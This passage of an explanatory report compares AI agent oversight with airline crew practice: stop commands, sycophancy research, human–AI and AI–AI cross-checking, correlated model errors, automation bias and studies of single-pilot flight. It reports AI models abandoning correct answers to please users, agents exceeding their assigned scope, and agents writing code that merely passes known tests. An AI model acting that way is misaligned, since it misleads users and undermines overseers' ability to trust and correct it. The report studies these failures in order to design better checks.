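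Training a model to defend its answers against objections could make it slower to stop when told to, and training it to give in at once could teach it to abandon correct answers. Developers need separate rules for objections and commands to stop, and preferably separate channels. A stop button that cuts off the agent's tools works even if the model misreads the user's message.

Stopping safely may take a few more steps. A go-around is itself a manoeuvre, which the crew briefs in advance. An agent told to stop halfway through moving customer records also needs a planned procedure, such as finishing or reversing the current record, starting no others, and reporting where it stopped. The working agreement should specify these steps, or the agent could count the rest of the job as "finishing".

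"Stop" also deserves more obedience than an order such as "Delete it anyway", because a mistaken stop usually costs only time.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, they replied to the assistants' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones, even after stating high confidence. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

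Developers had trained all five assistants partly on human approval. In the usual method, people choose which of two answers they prefer. The developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, the assistant learns to agree.

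To test whether people prefer agreement, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 of these comparisons using 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's views. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But any single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by about six percentage points at most, and people also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers selected more strongly for answers that the preference model scored highly, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

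Approval is only part of the explanation. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. When a user objected without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training gave up more of them. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only on example conversations gave way most, and training on preferences then made it firmer. In the OLMo 2 family, models gave way more after each stage of training.

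Yao and colleagues found a different pattern when the claim came in the same message as the question. Even base models gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong. That is defensible, because expertise is evidence in a way that rank is not. But "I insist the answer is B" swayed the models more than a plain statement that a professor had said B, even though insisting adds no evidence.

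### How often models give way

How often a model changes its answer depends heavily on what the user says. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15–34% when the user asserted something false. Yao and colleagues also found that naming an alternative was more likely to change a model's answer than expressing doubt alone. When the user replied, "I think the answer is B", the trained models switched from a correct answer to the wrong one named in 61–100% of cases, but they followed the same sentence in only 12–52% of cases when it came before the question.

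More recent commercial models can do much better, although they vary widely. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested them on statics, the study of forces in structures at rest. A student showed the model a correct solution but insisted that it was wrong. On problems the commercial models had already solved, they agreed with the student 12.4% of the time, with rates from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

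Skill at solving the problems did not fully predict how often a model confirmed correct work. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 64.5% of the problems but confirmed correct work 76% of the time. But a model that approved every solution would score perfectly on this part of the test, so the score means little unless the model can also find errors in bad work.

These rates are hard to compare because each study words the challenge differently. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one sycophancy test, notes that such tests usually keep their wording fixed, and cites evidence that results change substantially depending on whether the user's view is phrased as a question or an assertion. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, write that researchers have not measured how people perceive the replies. A user who reads "You're right, I apologise" may not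 notice that the answer below it is unchanged.

### When giving way pays

A challenge can lead a model to correct a wrong answer as well as abandon a right one, so counting only the abandoned right answers is not enough. Suppose an agent decides whether to pay or hold each of 100 invoices and gets 80 right. The manager replies "I don't think that's right" to every decision. The agent then abandons 24 of its 80 right answers (30%) and corrects 12 of its 20 wrong ones (60%), which leaves it with 68 right.

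*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) gives a formula for the break-even point. If *a* is the AI's initial accuracy, *k* the share of right answers it gives up when challenged and *c* the share of wrong ones it corrects, challenging every answer changes its accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. Accuracy rises only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For the invoice agent, that threshold is 0.6/0.9, or about 67%. At 80% accuracy, the agent would lose more right answers than it gained.

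A manager is more useful if she objects only when she thinks a decision is wrong. Suppose she is as likely to recognize a right decision as a wrong one. The table compares the invoice agent, which reverses only some of the decisions she questions, with an agent that reverses all of them.

| Manager's accuracy | Objections | Justified objections | Right afterwards, agent sometimes gives way | Right afterwards, agent always gives way |
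|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 74 | 50 |
| 67% | 40 | 13 | 80 | 67 |
| 80% | 32 | 16 | 85 | 80 |
| 90% | 26 | 18 | 88 | 90 |

The invoice agent benefits once the manager is right more than two-thirds of the time, at which point one objection in three is justified. The pushover agent benefits only if she is more accurate than it is, in which case she might as well make the decisions herself.

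Ideally, the agent would weigh a manager's objection by how often she has been right. If the agent is 80% sure of a decision, the odds that the decision is right are 4 to 1. If the manager is right 70% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the agent's, her objection divides those odds by 70/30. This lowers them to about 1.7 to 1, or 63%, so the agent should keep its answer but express less confidence. If she is right 90% of the time, the agent's confidence falls to 31% and it should change its answer. An organisation could estimate her accuracy by logging her objections and checking a sample of all the decisions, including those she did not object to.

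### Room to think again

Lee measured both kinds of change in four small open models, using multiple-choice exam questions. After each answer, the user objected without giving a reason, and the model could write a reply before answering again. The length of that reply made a large difference to the results.

The model Qwen3-4B started at about 66% accuracy. When Lee limited its reply to 96 tokens (words or parts of words), it gave up 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could have been due to chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it gave up more of its right answers (13.6%) but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A test that cuts the model off early can therefore make a useful challenge look harmful.

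Another model, OLMo-2 7B, began 80% of its longer replies by conceding to the user but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. When it had to answer without reasoning first, it never changed its answer.

By contrast, *Not One Belief* (2026), which dealt with short factual answers, found that challenges without reasons made models abandon correct answers but did not help them correct wrong ones. The difference might arise because a model can find a slip in a calculation by reworking it, but can't work out a date it never learned. If so, "Are you sure?" is a reasonable reply to a fuel calculation but a poor one to the name of a runway, which the dispatcher should look up.

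### Too stubborn and too easily shaken

Models can also be too reluctant to change their answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured the confidence of Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview with and without a memory of their first answer. Researchers cannot do this with people, who remember what they said. Choosing an answer made the models more confident in it, and so less likely to change it. But they also gave too much weight to opposing advice compared with supporting advice.

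These findings are compatible because a model changes its answer when the effect of a challenge exceeds its initial preference for that answer, and both can be too strong. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately. They defined an answer's lead as the natural logarithm of its probability divided by that of the alternative, and the push as the amount by which the user's claim reduced that lead. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the alternative 5%, the lead is ln(90/5), or 2.9, so a push of 3 changes the answer. If the probabilities are 98% and 0.5%, the lead is 5.3, and the same push doesn't change the answer.

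Training beyond the base model made the typical lead two to 20 times as large, while accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. A model trained this way may resist bad suggestions only because it is firmer about everything, including its mistakes. Yet models often abandoned firm answers in conversation, and some gave up nearly all their firmest correct answers when the user named an alternative. A captain who behaved this way would ignore a hint about fuel but accept a wrong altitude as soon as a colleague stated it.

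### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to change its answer without a reason. Lee tried this with Qwen3-4B and found no measurable effect. When replies were short, the model gave up 7.3% of its right answers with the instruction and 7.9% without it. A larger model might follow the instruction better.

Lee also tried steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. At one setting, Qwen3-4B stopped giving up right answers, but it also corrected only 1.5% of its wrong ones, down from 13.8%. Its accuracy did not change. Steering only when the model was known to be right raised accuracy by 6.9 points, but using the best available guess of when it was right raised accuracy by no more than 0.4 points.

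The longer replies in Lee's experiment suggest that letting the model reason before it answers is more promising, but results elsewhere are mixed. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), reasoning made some models less likely to change their answer after "Are you sure?" and barely affected others. OpenAI's o3-mini almost never changed its answer. However, the paper's measure counts every change as sycophancy, so it penalises a model that corrects itself.

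Developers can also change the training. Jerry Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy in 2023 by training models further on simple artificial examples, as *Not One Belief* notes. Sharma and colleagues had a preference model choose the best of several answers to each question, and it chose more truthful answers when it was given a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Among the models Yao and colleagues tested, the finished version of Qwen2.5 gave up nearly all its loosely held answers when the user named an alternative, but only about a quarter of its firmest. That is closer to how a good crew member behaves, though the researchers could not tell which part of the training produced it.

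A captain would also ask the challenger, "What makes you think so?" An AI agent can do the same, but it has to check the reply, because a bad argument can do more harm than no argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models exercises together with wrong suggestions in three forms. The most harmful form, a wrong solution that another model had produced, reduced performance by 34% in relative terms. The other two reduced it by 11% and 7%. Some of the models that performed best without suggestions were among the most vulnerable to wrong ones.

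An agent whose answer is challenged should ask for something it can verify, such as an invoice number or a log entry, and not just an explanation. It might also rework the problem before it considers the user's proposed answer. Yao and colleagues found that mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of saying that a professor had chosen it. The agent could avoid some of that influence by starting a new session that contains only the original question, then comparing the two results. This would take longer, so it makes most sense when a mistake would be serious.

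### Testing whether an agent stops

Sycophancy tests score a model's answers, so they cannot show whether an agent will stop in the middle of a task. Developers also cannot assume that an agreeable model will be obedient. Yao and colleagues found that even two forms of agreeableness, accepting a claim in the question and giving in to a later objection, arose at different stages of training.

A developer could test whether an agent stops when told to by giving it a long task, sending "stop" at an unpredictable moment and counting the actions it takes afterwards. Some trials should give no reason for the order and others should give a bad reason, because the agent should stop either way. In some trials, the order should come when the task is nearly done and finishing would look most sensible. In others, the user should say only "that's wrong", to check that the agent has not learned to stop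 work at every criticism.

Limits on scope need the same kind of test. An agent told to change only the administrators' login page should keep to that limit even if it finds a related fault elsewhere. It can report the fault and ask for permission to fix it. Passing the test would not justify removing the technical barriers, since agents have gone beyond their assigned scope both in tests and in real use.

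## Cross-checking when one of the checkers is an AI

A challenge can correct only errors that somebody has noticed. Crews notice more errors by cross-checking, in which a second person examines the same setting, calculation or decision. A wrong altitude, for example, then gets through only if both pilots miss it.

For a cross-check to work, the checkers must fail on different cases, because a second check adds nothing if it misses the same errors as the first. Each checker must also actually check, and people tend to check less when they think someone or something else is doing it.

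### The arithmetic of a double check

Suppose an AI agent and a manager both search a firm's invoices for mistakes, and each misses a share *p* of them. The correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The share that gets past both is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The *p*² term is the chance that two independent checkers both miss an error. The rest is the added chance that both miss it because they have trouble with the same invoices.

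If the AI agent and the manager each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9). The manager still catches 90% of all errors, but only 45% of those the agent misses, which are the ones the firm needs her to catch.

Suppose a person and an AI agent each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. Now suppose the person relaxes because the agent is also checking, and misses 40%. Even if their misses are still independent, 4% of errors get past both (0.1 × 0.4), four times as many as before. A better agent may not make up for this. If the agent's miss rate halves to 5% while the person's stays at 40%, the pair misses 2%, still twice as many as when each missed 10%.

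The two problems can occur together. For unequal miss rates *p* and *q*, the formula becomes *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). If the agent misses 10% of errors, the manager misses 40%, and the correlation is only 0.2, then 6.9% of errors get past both. The manager therefore catches less than a third of what the agent misses.

These figures count an error as caught if either checker flags it and somebody acts on the flag. They leave out false alarms, which also add up when two checkers can each raise them.

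### Automation bias in crews

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking. In the 1990s, psychologists distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine despite evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

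The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed these instructions an average of 3.92 times.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can therefore know that a machine is fallible and still stop looking for what it misses. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

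A second experiment tested whether another person would help. With the same kind of aid, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, as pilot and copilot. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a copilot made no significant difference to either number. If two people had each missed 31% of the events (1.85 out of 6) independently, a pair would have missed about 10%.

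The copilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so they were not watching full-time, but a first officer handling the radio isn't either. Skitka had suggested that people might put in less effort when they share a task. The published version, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, also reports that pairs and individuals were equally likely to make errors.

Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one measurably reduced their errors. Explaining automation bias to them did reduce commission errors, in which they followed a wrong instruction, to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. It did not reduce omission errors, in which the aid missed an event and so gave them no instruction to check.

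Airline pilots have far more training than these students, but they make the same kinds of error. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there, so a pilot's report that he checked is weak evidence that he did.

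Mosier's group also tried to make pilots feel more accountable for how they used the automation, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of this attempt, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers made that comparison after the experiment, and careful pilots may simply have been more likely to feel accountable. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in crews of two, but that experiment had no pilots working alone for comparison.

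Professionals who check the work of current AI systems miss many errors too. In the experiment on AI job titles, managers at firms with AI agents on their organisation charts missed more than half of the deliberate errors, whether the label was "AI tool" or "AI employee". The experiment varied only the label, so it doesn't show how many errors the managers would have found with no AI involved. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compared Airbus and Boeing and concluded that a system's interface contributes to automation bias even when its users are highly trained.

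### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

A team of a person and an AI can be judged by whether it does better than the person alone, or by the higher standard of whether it does better than either of them alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested teams against both standards by combining the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which gives the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

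On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 81%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time but people only 55%, and together they reached 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

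The hotel reviews show how much the final choice matters. If their mistakes had been independent, at least one of the person and the AI would have been right on 88% of reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45), but the combination scored 69% because people often picked the wrong answer. In more than 95% of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. A cross-check needs a better way to settle disagreements, such as checking the purchase order when the manager and the agent disagree about an invoice.

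The effect of combining people and AI also varied with the type of task. It was negative for decisions, where people chose among fixed options (−0.27). It was positive for tasks such as writing or making images (0.19), but that estimate rested on only 34 results and could have been due to chance. Checking mostly involves decisions, so the negative figure is more relevant.

*AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), by the same researchers, uses AI agents to find and analyse new experiments. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all new to the analysis, and shows the same pattern. People did better with AI than alone (0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). The second figure uses only the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The AI agents could have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each step.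 Still, more capable AI has evidently not solved the problem.

Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task had better results in the update. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. Neither analysis establishes that dividing the work caused the improvement. A firm that wants a double check would lose it by dividing the work, because each invoice would then have only one checker. Dividing the work makes sense when the firm knows which checker is better at what, for example if the agent reliably catches wrong totals and the manager reliably spots suppliers who do not exist.

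### One AI model checking another

A firm could replace the manager with a second AI model, which would not get bored or relax. This helps meet the condition that each checker really checks, but language models often fail on the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company or with the same design, but also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar conclusion.

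This overlap distorts the grades that models give each other. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the marking key for others. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the marking model had made the same mistake.

The formula for double checks needs a different number, the correlation between the two checkers' errors of any kind. Chen (2026) measured it for 15 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a paper from the company KAIKAKU. On a mix of general questions, the correlation averaged 0.46 between models from different families and 0.53 between models from the same family. On a harder test, the figures were 0.38 and 0.40.

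If two reviewing models each miss 10% of errors and their misses correlate like this, both miss about 5.1% of errors on the general mix if they are from different families and 5.8% if they are from the same one. On the harder test, the figures are 4.4% and 4.6%. Adding a second model roughly halves the errors that get through, whereas an independent one would cut them by 90%, and choosing a model from a different family makes little difference. This assumes that models which answer the same questions wrongly also miss the same errors when reviewing work, which Chen did not test.

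Adding more models helps less than the formula for pairs suggests. In Chen's larger pool, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, about two and a half times as many as their pairwise correlations predicted. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best model on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which.

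A copy of the same model is the weakest choice of checker. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities. The errors in two answers from one model correlated at about 0.91, and those from two different models at 0.59. These correlations describe the size and direction of errors, so they can't be used in the formula for missed errors, but they show how little a firm learns from asking the same model again.

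People seem to differ from one another more than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. That is a reason to keep a person among the checkers, but neither range shows how much a person's errors overlap with a model's, which a manager who checks an AI would need to know.

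Reviewing work differs somewhat from answering questions, and Song (2026) tested it more directly in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another developer's model found 56.7%.

The outside model may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was different. The two models together did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the strongest outside model, and a cheaper outside model did no better than the original. The result is suggestive at best, since Song also discloses serious problems with the data, including a set of reviews he excluded because he could not confirm that a model had written them.

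A reviewing model also has less to find if the writer has already checked carefully. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each reviewed their own drafts with opposite effects, most plausibly because one had checked its draft more than the other before submitting it. Some reviews broke correct code.

A firm that still wants two models should compare their failures as well as their brand names. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by measuring how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together. The program needs less space for a pair of texts that share many patterns. After correction for chance, the least similar pairs of models had about half as much overlap in their wrong answers as the most similar pairs, but even they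 failed together more often than chance would predict. Testing both models on the firm's own past errors would be simpler and more relevant.

Pairing an AI reviewer with a person has shown some benefit in software. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people working without them. The models also reported bugs that did not exist, but a person working with the model reported fewer of these than the model alone. A person in this arrangement has a concrete claim to check, the situation where Skitka's training helped.

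### Keeping the checks apart

An outside test is the best-measured way to make a check independent. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. The agents could write and run their own tests, but hidden tests based on those of the projects' original developers determined whether the work was right.

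On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains. They usually declared a request finished when their own tests passed, but those tests could contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Having models review the code did not solve the problem. Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished piece of code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

The researchers then told the agent whenever the hidden tests had failed and let it try once more. Chain completion rose to 59%, a gain of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. But the retries also raised the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 points. When agents were told which test had failed, they fixed a quarter to a half of their mistakes, compared with a tenth to a third when they weren't. But an agent that knows the test might write code that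 merely passes it, so a firm would need to keep some tests hidden.

Most office work has no ready-made tests, but a firm can still give its checkers different evidence. If the agent reads an invoice and writes a summary, and the manager checks only the summary, she cannot tell whether the agent misread a figure. She could instead compare the payment with the purchase order or ask the warehouse whether the goods arrived. Boeing made a similar change when it had MCAS compare two angle-of-attack sensors. Somebody has to maintain the second source and resolve any disagreements.

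Merely hiding the conversation from a reviewing model achieves much less. In Song's experiment, a review in a fresh session scored 1.5 points higher than one in the original conversation, a difference that could have been due to chance. Withholding the original request from the reviewer raised the scores of the two weaker outside models by 2 to 3 points and did not help the strongest one. A model in a fresh session doesn't see the earlier conversation but still has the same training.

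A person can also record her own answer before she sees the AI's. The manager would mark the invoices she considers wrong, save her list, and only then open the agent's. That way the agent's list can't influence hers, and both of them can recheck the invoices on which the lists differ. The Mars landing experiments support part of this idea, since people did better when they studied the background first. But they did not have to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, so the experiments did not test the whole procedure.

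Under this procedure, the manager does all the work herself, so the AI saves her no time. A firm could limit the procedure to large payments and a random sample of the rest. The sample would also show whether she finds fewer errors when she sees the agent's list first, as she would on ordinary days.

The firm can measure both conditions directly by planting errors. Suppose it hides 200 wrong invoices among the real ones, and the manager and the agent check them separately. Each misses 20, including 11 that both miss. If their misses were independent, they would have only about two in common (200 × 0.1 × 0.1), so the double check lets through more than five times as many errors as the firm might have assumed. The correlation between their misses is (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.5.

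A small test would not be enough. If the manager misses 5 of 50 planted errors, her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The firm also has to remove every planted invoice before payment, and invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Errors taken from past cases would be more realistic, provided neither checker has seen them. The firm should plant some among the invoices the agent has already approved, because neither a copilot nor better training reduced omission errors.

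## Whether an AI can take a pilot's seat

The two pilots on a flight deck check each other's work, and aircraft manufacturers have proposed removing one of them for at least part of the flight. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots take off and land together, but one rests during part of the cruise while the other flies alone. Under single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot flies the whole way. The eMCO proposal is meant for long flights, which now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns sleeping.

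European guidance already lets one airline pilot nap in cruise for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to wake up properly, which leaves the other pilot alone at the controls (Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). The proposed rest periods would last two to two and a half hours. Single pilots also fly small business jets such as the HondaJet. According to *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), regulators accept this partly because a crash would kill fewer people. The safety record of small jets therefore cannot show whether one pilot is enough for an airliner with 300 passengers.

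### What the second pilot does

Much of a second pilot's work has little to do with moving the controls. Existing systems do some of this work well and some of it hardly at all.

Machines are good at monitoring for dangers that engineers can specify in advance. Airliners already warn of terrain, traffic and failing systems, and some can automatically fly the escape manoeuvre after a collision warning. Machines do worse when a fault produces plausible data. If someone on the ground transmits false GPS signals, the aircraft may show the wrong position without any alert. Zon and Roelen write that detection then depends on a pilot's training, experience and alertness, and a crew of two has two chances to notice.

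Machines can also challenge a pilot who breaks a known rule, for instance by trying to land with the wheels up. Zon and Roelen expect aircraft systems to cross-check some other predictable tasks, but not every decision. The choice between two diversion airports may depend on the weather, a passenger's illness and runway length. A pilot who makes that choice alone has to check their own reasoning.

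Automation has already reduced the workload two pilots would share. The autopilot flies, text messages from controllers replace some radio calls, and some aircraft automatically start an emergency descent if the cabin loses pressure. But a fire can create many tasks at once. The pilot may have to put on an oxygen mask and goggles, switch off one system after another to see whether the smoke changes, choose an airport, and load the route to it.

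A second pilot can notice that the first is ill. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) describes a Boeing system that partly automates this monitoring by displaying "PILOT RESPONSE" if nobody has used certain switches or the radio for a set time. The system detects only inactivity, which is normal in cruise, and it does not give the message below 20,000 feet, in a climb or with the flaps extended. A colleague can also see closed eyes, sweat or an illogical input, and ask about it.

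Improvisation is the hardest part of a pilot's job to specify. In 1989, an engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart and disabled all the hydraulics, so the flight controls stopped working. An instructor travelling as a passenger helped the crew steer with the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft broke up on landing at Sioux City, Iowa, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. NASA later landed an MD-11 using software that controlled the aircraft with engine thrust alone. A machine can therefore use this technique, but only after somebody has thought of the problem.

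Roelen and van Droogenbroeck judged in 2025 that automation could not match a trained pilot's decisions in unpredictable emergencies. AI agents have improved a good deal since then, but a regulator would want evidence of that improvement in aircraft emergencies before relying on it.

### New work for the pilot who remains

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued that giving one task to a machine changes the whole job. People have to set the machine up, watch it and work out what it is doing, and they change their own skills and routines to suit it. The title refers to lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which engineers have long used to divide work. Such lists assume that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the job as it was. Designers who hope to replace the second pilot by automating one task at a time should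 therefore ask how the person and the machine will work together, as well as which of them does what.

Having one pilot fly alone in cruise while the other rests would create several extra tasks. Before the rest, the crew would have to hold an additional briefing on alternate airports, the weather and possible failures. The remaining pilot would then have to keep judging whether to wake his colleague. He might have to press a button now and then to show a monitoring system that he is awake, and a member of the cabin crew might have to check on him every 15 minutes. When his colleague returns, he would have to brief her, perhaps during the emergency that made him call her.

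On a single-pilot airliner, the job would change even more. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that the aircraft would in practice have to be able to fly itself, because its only pilot might collapse at any moment. The pilot would spend most of the flight monitoring and would occasionally have to make an unexpected decision. Long quiet periods reduce alertness, and researchers do not yet fully understand how a sudden rise in workload affects the decisions that follow. The job would poorly prepare pilots for the unforeseen events they would still be there to handle.

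### The study for EASA

EASA managed an EU-funded study of both concepts. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the research, and its partners included the German Aerospace Centre. The researchers listed situations that a crew might meet in cruise, from a routine radio call to a fire, and compared how two pilots would handle each with how one pilot would. They also reviewed earlier research, interviewed people in the industry, analysed survey responses from 6,300 pilots and ran two simulator experiments.

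The first experiment took place in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The pilot in command always left to rest, and the other pilot flew alone (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). In one scenario, a passenger became ill on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires and slowly got worse, so the pilot had to decide when to call for help. In the other, a hydraulic problem developed into the failure of two hydraulic systems.

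Pilots who called their colleague back early in the medical emergency had a lower workload than those who waited. One lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they went through the options together. The hydraulic failure gave some lone pilots a high workload, though this varied widely between crews. Almost all participants were concerned about the lack of cross-checking.

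The resting pilots in Munich waited in a briefing room or at a coffee bar instead of sleeping, and returned about two minutes after the call. The procedure then barred them from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, to imitate sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows sleep. Most crews had trouble following this rule, and several pilots called it unrealistic. A captain who can see a mistake developing will probably step in before the 15 minutes are up.

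The second experiment, in an A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and waking. In 80% of the crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews dealt with an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one. This result favours the proposal, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back on the flight deck when the fire began. Crews also reported that it was difficult to come together as a team again, although the researchers had not given them a procedure for the return briefing.

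Zon and Roelen conclude that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for eMCO. No available instrument detects every kind of incapacitation as well as a colleague does, and they found no technology or procedure that makes up for the missing cross-check. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, and pilots are poor judges of their own recovery.

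Some of the gaps concern pilots' basic physical needs. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average, but a pilot flying alone could not leave the seat while the other rested for up to two and a half hours. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. Even if the aircraft descended automatically to breathable air, the sleeping pilot would have to wake, realise what had happened and put on a mask within that time.

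The researchers could not judge whether the manufacturers' planned systems would close the gaps, because the manufacturers had not given them details. EASA notes that the study's conclusion takes current cockpits as its reference. The study did not show that flying alone in cruise is dangerous, and a manufacturer could reopen the question by publishing good test results for, say, an incapacitation detector.

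### One pilot from take-off to landing

NASA has tested how airline pilots cope when flying alone with current equipment. In *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations*, Bailey and colleagues (2017) had 36 pilots fly normal flights and system failures in a Boeing 737 simulator. Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than crews of two, and they rated safety and their own performance lower. The pilots still overcame every failure in every crew arrangement. These results suggest that a healthy lone pilot can usually cope, but with less spare capacity. They do not show what would happen if that pilot became incapacitated.

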